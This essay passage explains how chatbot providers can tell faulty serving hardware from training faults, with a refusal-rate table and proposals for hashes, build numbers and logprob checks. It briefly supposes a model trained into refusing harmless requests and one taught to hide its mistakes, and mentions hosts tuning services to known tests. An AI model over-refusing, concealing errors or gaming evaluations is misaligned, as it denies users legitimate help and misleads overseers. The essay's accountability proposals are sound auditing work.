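Now suppose the company skips these steps, assumes the model has become too cautious, and retrains it. A simplified calculation shows the danger. Say the model begins each answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". For a typical harmless question, "Sorry" normally scores 3.9 points lower than "Sure", which gives a 2% chance of refusal. For a certain harmful request, "Sorry" scores 3 points higher, which gives a 95% chance. The faulty kernel adds 2.6 points to "Sorry", and the retraining subtracts 2.6 to compensate.

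| Weights | Kernel | Refuses the harmless question | Refuses the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Good | 2% | 95% |
| Original | Faulty | 21% | 99.6% |
| Retrained | Faulty | 2% | 95% |
| Retrained | Good | 0.2% | 60% |

On the faulty machines, the retrained model behaves as intended. On the healthy ones, it now answers 40% of the harmful requests instead of 5%. The company may not notice, because its results on harmless questions look better than ever. When someone replaces the kernel on the faulty machines, they become too permissive as well, and the engineers will probably blame the new kernel.

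Real training would not shift every request by the same amount, but the company would still have changed the weights on every machine to correct an error that existed only on some of them.

Rewriting the rules does less harm at first, because the document alone does not change the chatbot's answers. But the company would publicly relax a policy that had never been too strict, and users would take the announcement as proof of their theory. If the new wording went into the system prompt, it could also weaken refusals on healthy servers, much as the retraining did.

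The opposite mistake is to blame the serving for a fault that came from training. Suppose the latest round of training rewarded caution too heavily, and the model now refuses harmless requests. Engineers would restore old software and replace machines, and the refusals would continue. The company might announce that it had fixed a bug, and complaints might fade for a while because people had learned to rephrase their questions. The next model could then pick up the same habit from the same training, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Unnecessary refusals are a fairly mild problem, but if training had taught the model to hide its mistakes, blaming a server fault for the odd answers would end the investigation of a more serious one.

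### Making "it was a bug" checkable

The most persuasive evidence a provider could publish is how many tasks the same weights completed on the faulty setup and on a good one, along with the tasks themselves. If the fault lies in public software, a short program that reproduces it is even better, like the one Anthropic released for the compiler bug. The provider should also give the start and end times, the share of requests affected on each platform, and how much worse those answers were. Anthropic never said how much worse the answers to its misrouted requests were.

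To support a claim that the weights did not change, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of the model file on the day of release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An independent auditor could later recompute the hash. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the servers had loaded it. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but they take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion weights, according to Chauvin and colleagues, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

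Providers could also attach a build number to every answer, identifying the version of the serving software and the type of chip. Users who saved their answers could then check whether the bad ones came from particular builds. They could compare groups of about 20 instead of looking for a 0.4-point fall in an average.

Some of the most useful evidence has to be collected before anything goes wrong. On the day of release, a company could record several thousand answers to fixed prompts on a carefully checked setup and publish them with the exact settings. Outsiders would then have a reference for checking a closed model without needing its weights. Moonshot already does something similar by publishing half of its test requests with its own service's results. Keeping the other half private would be wise, since a host could otherwise tune its service to the known questions.

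Logprobs would also help people check whether a fault has been fixed. If a company says it has removed a faulty kernel and left the weights alone, the average logprobs for a fixed prompt should return to roughly their old values. Anyone who had been sending the letter "x" every hour could compare the new values with those from before the incident.
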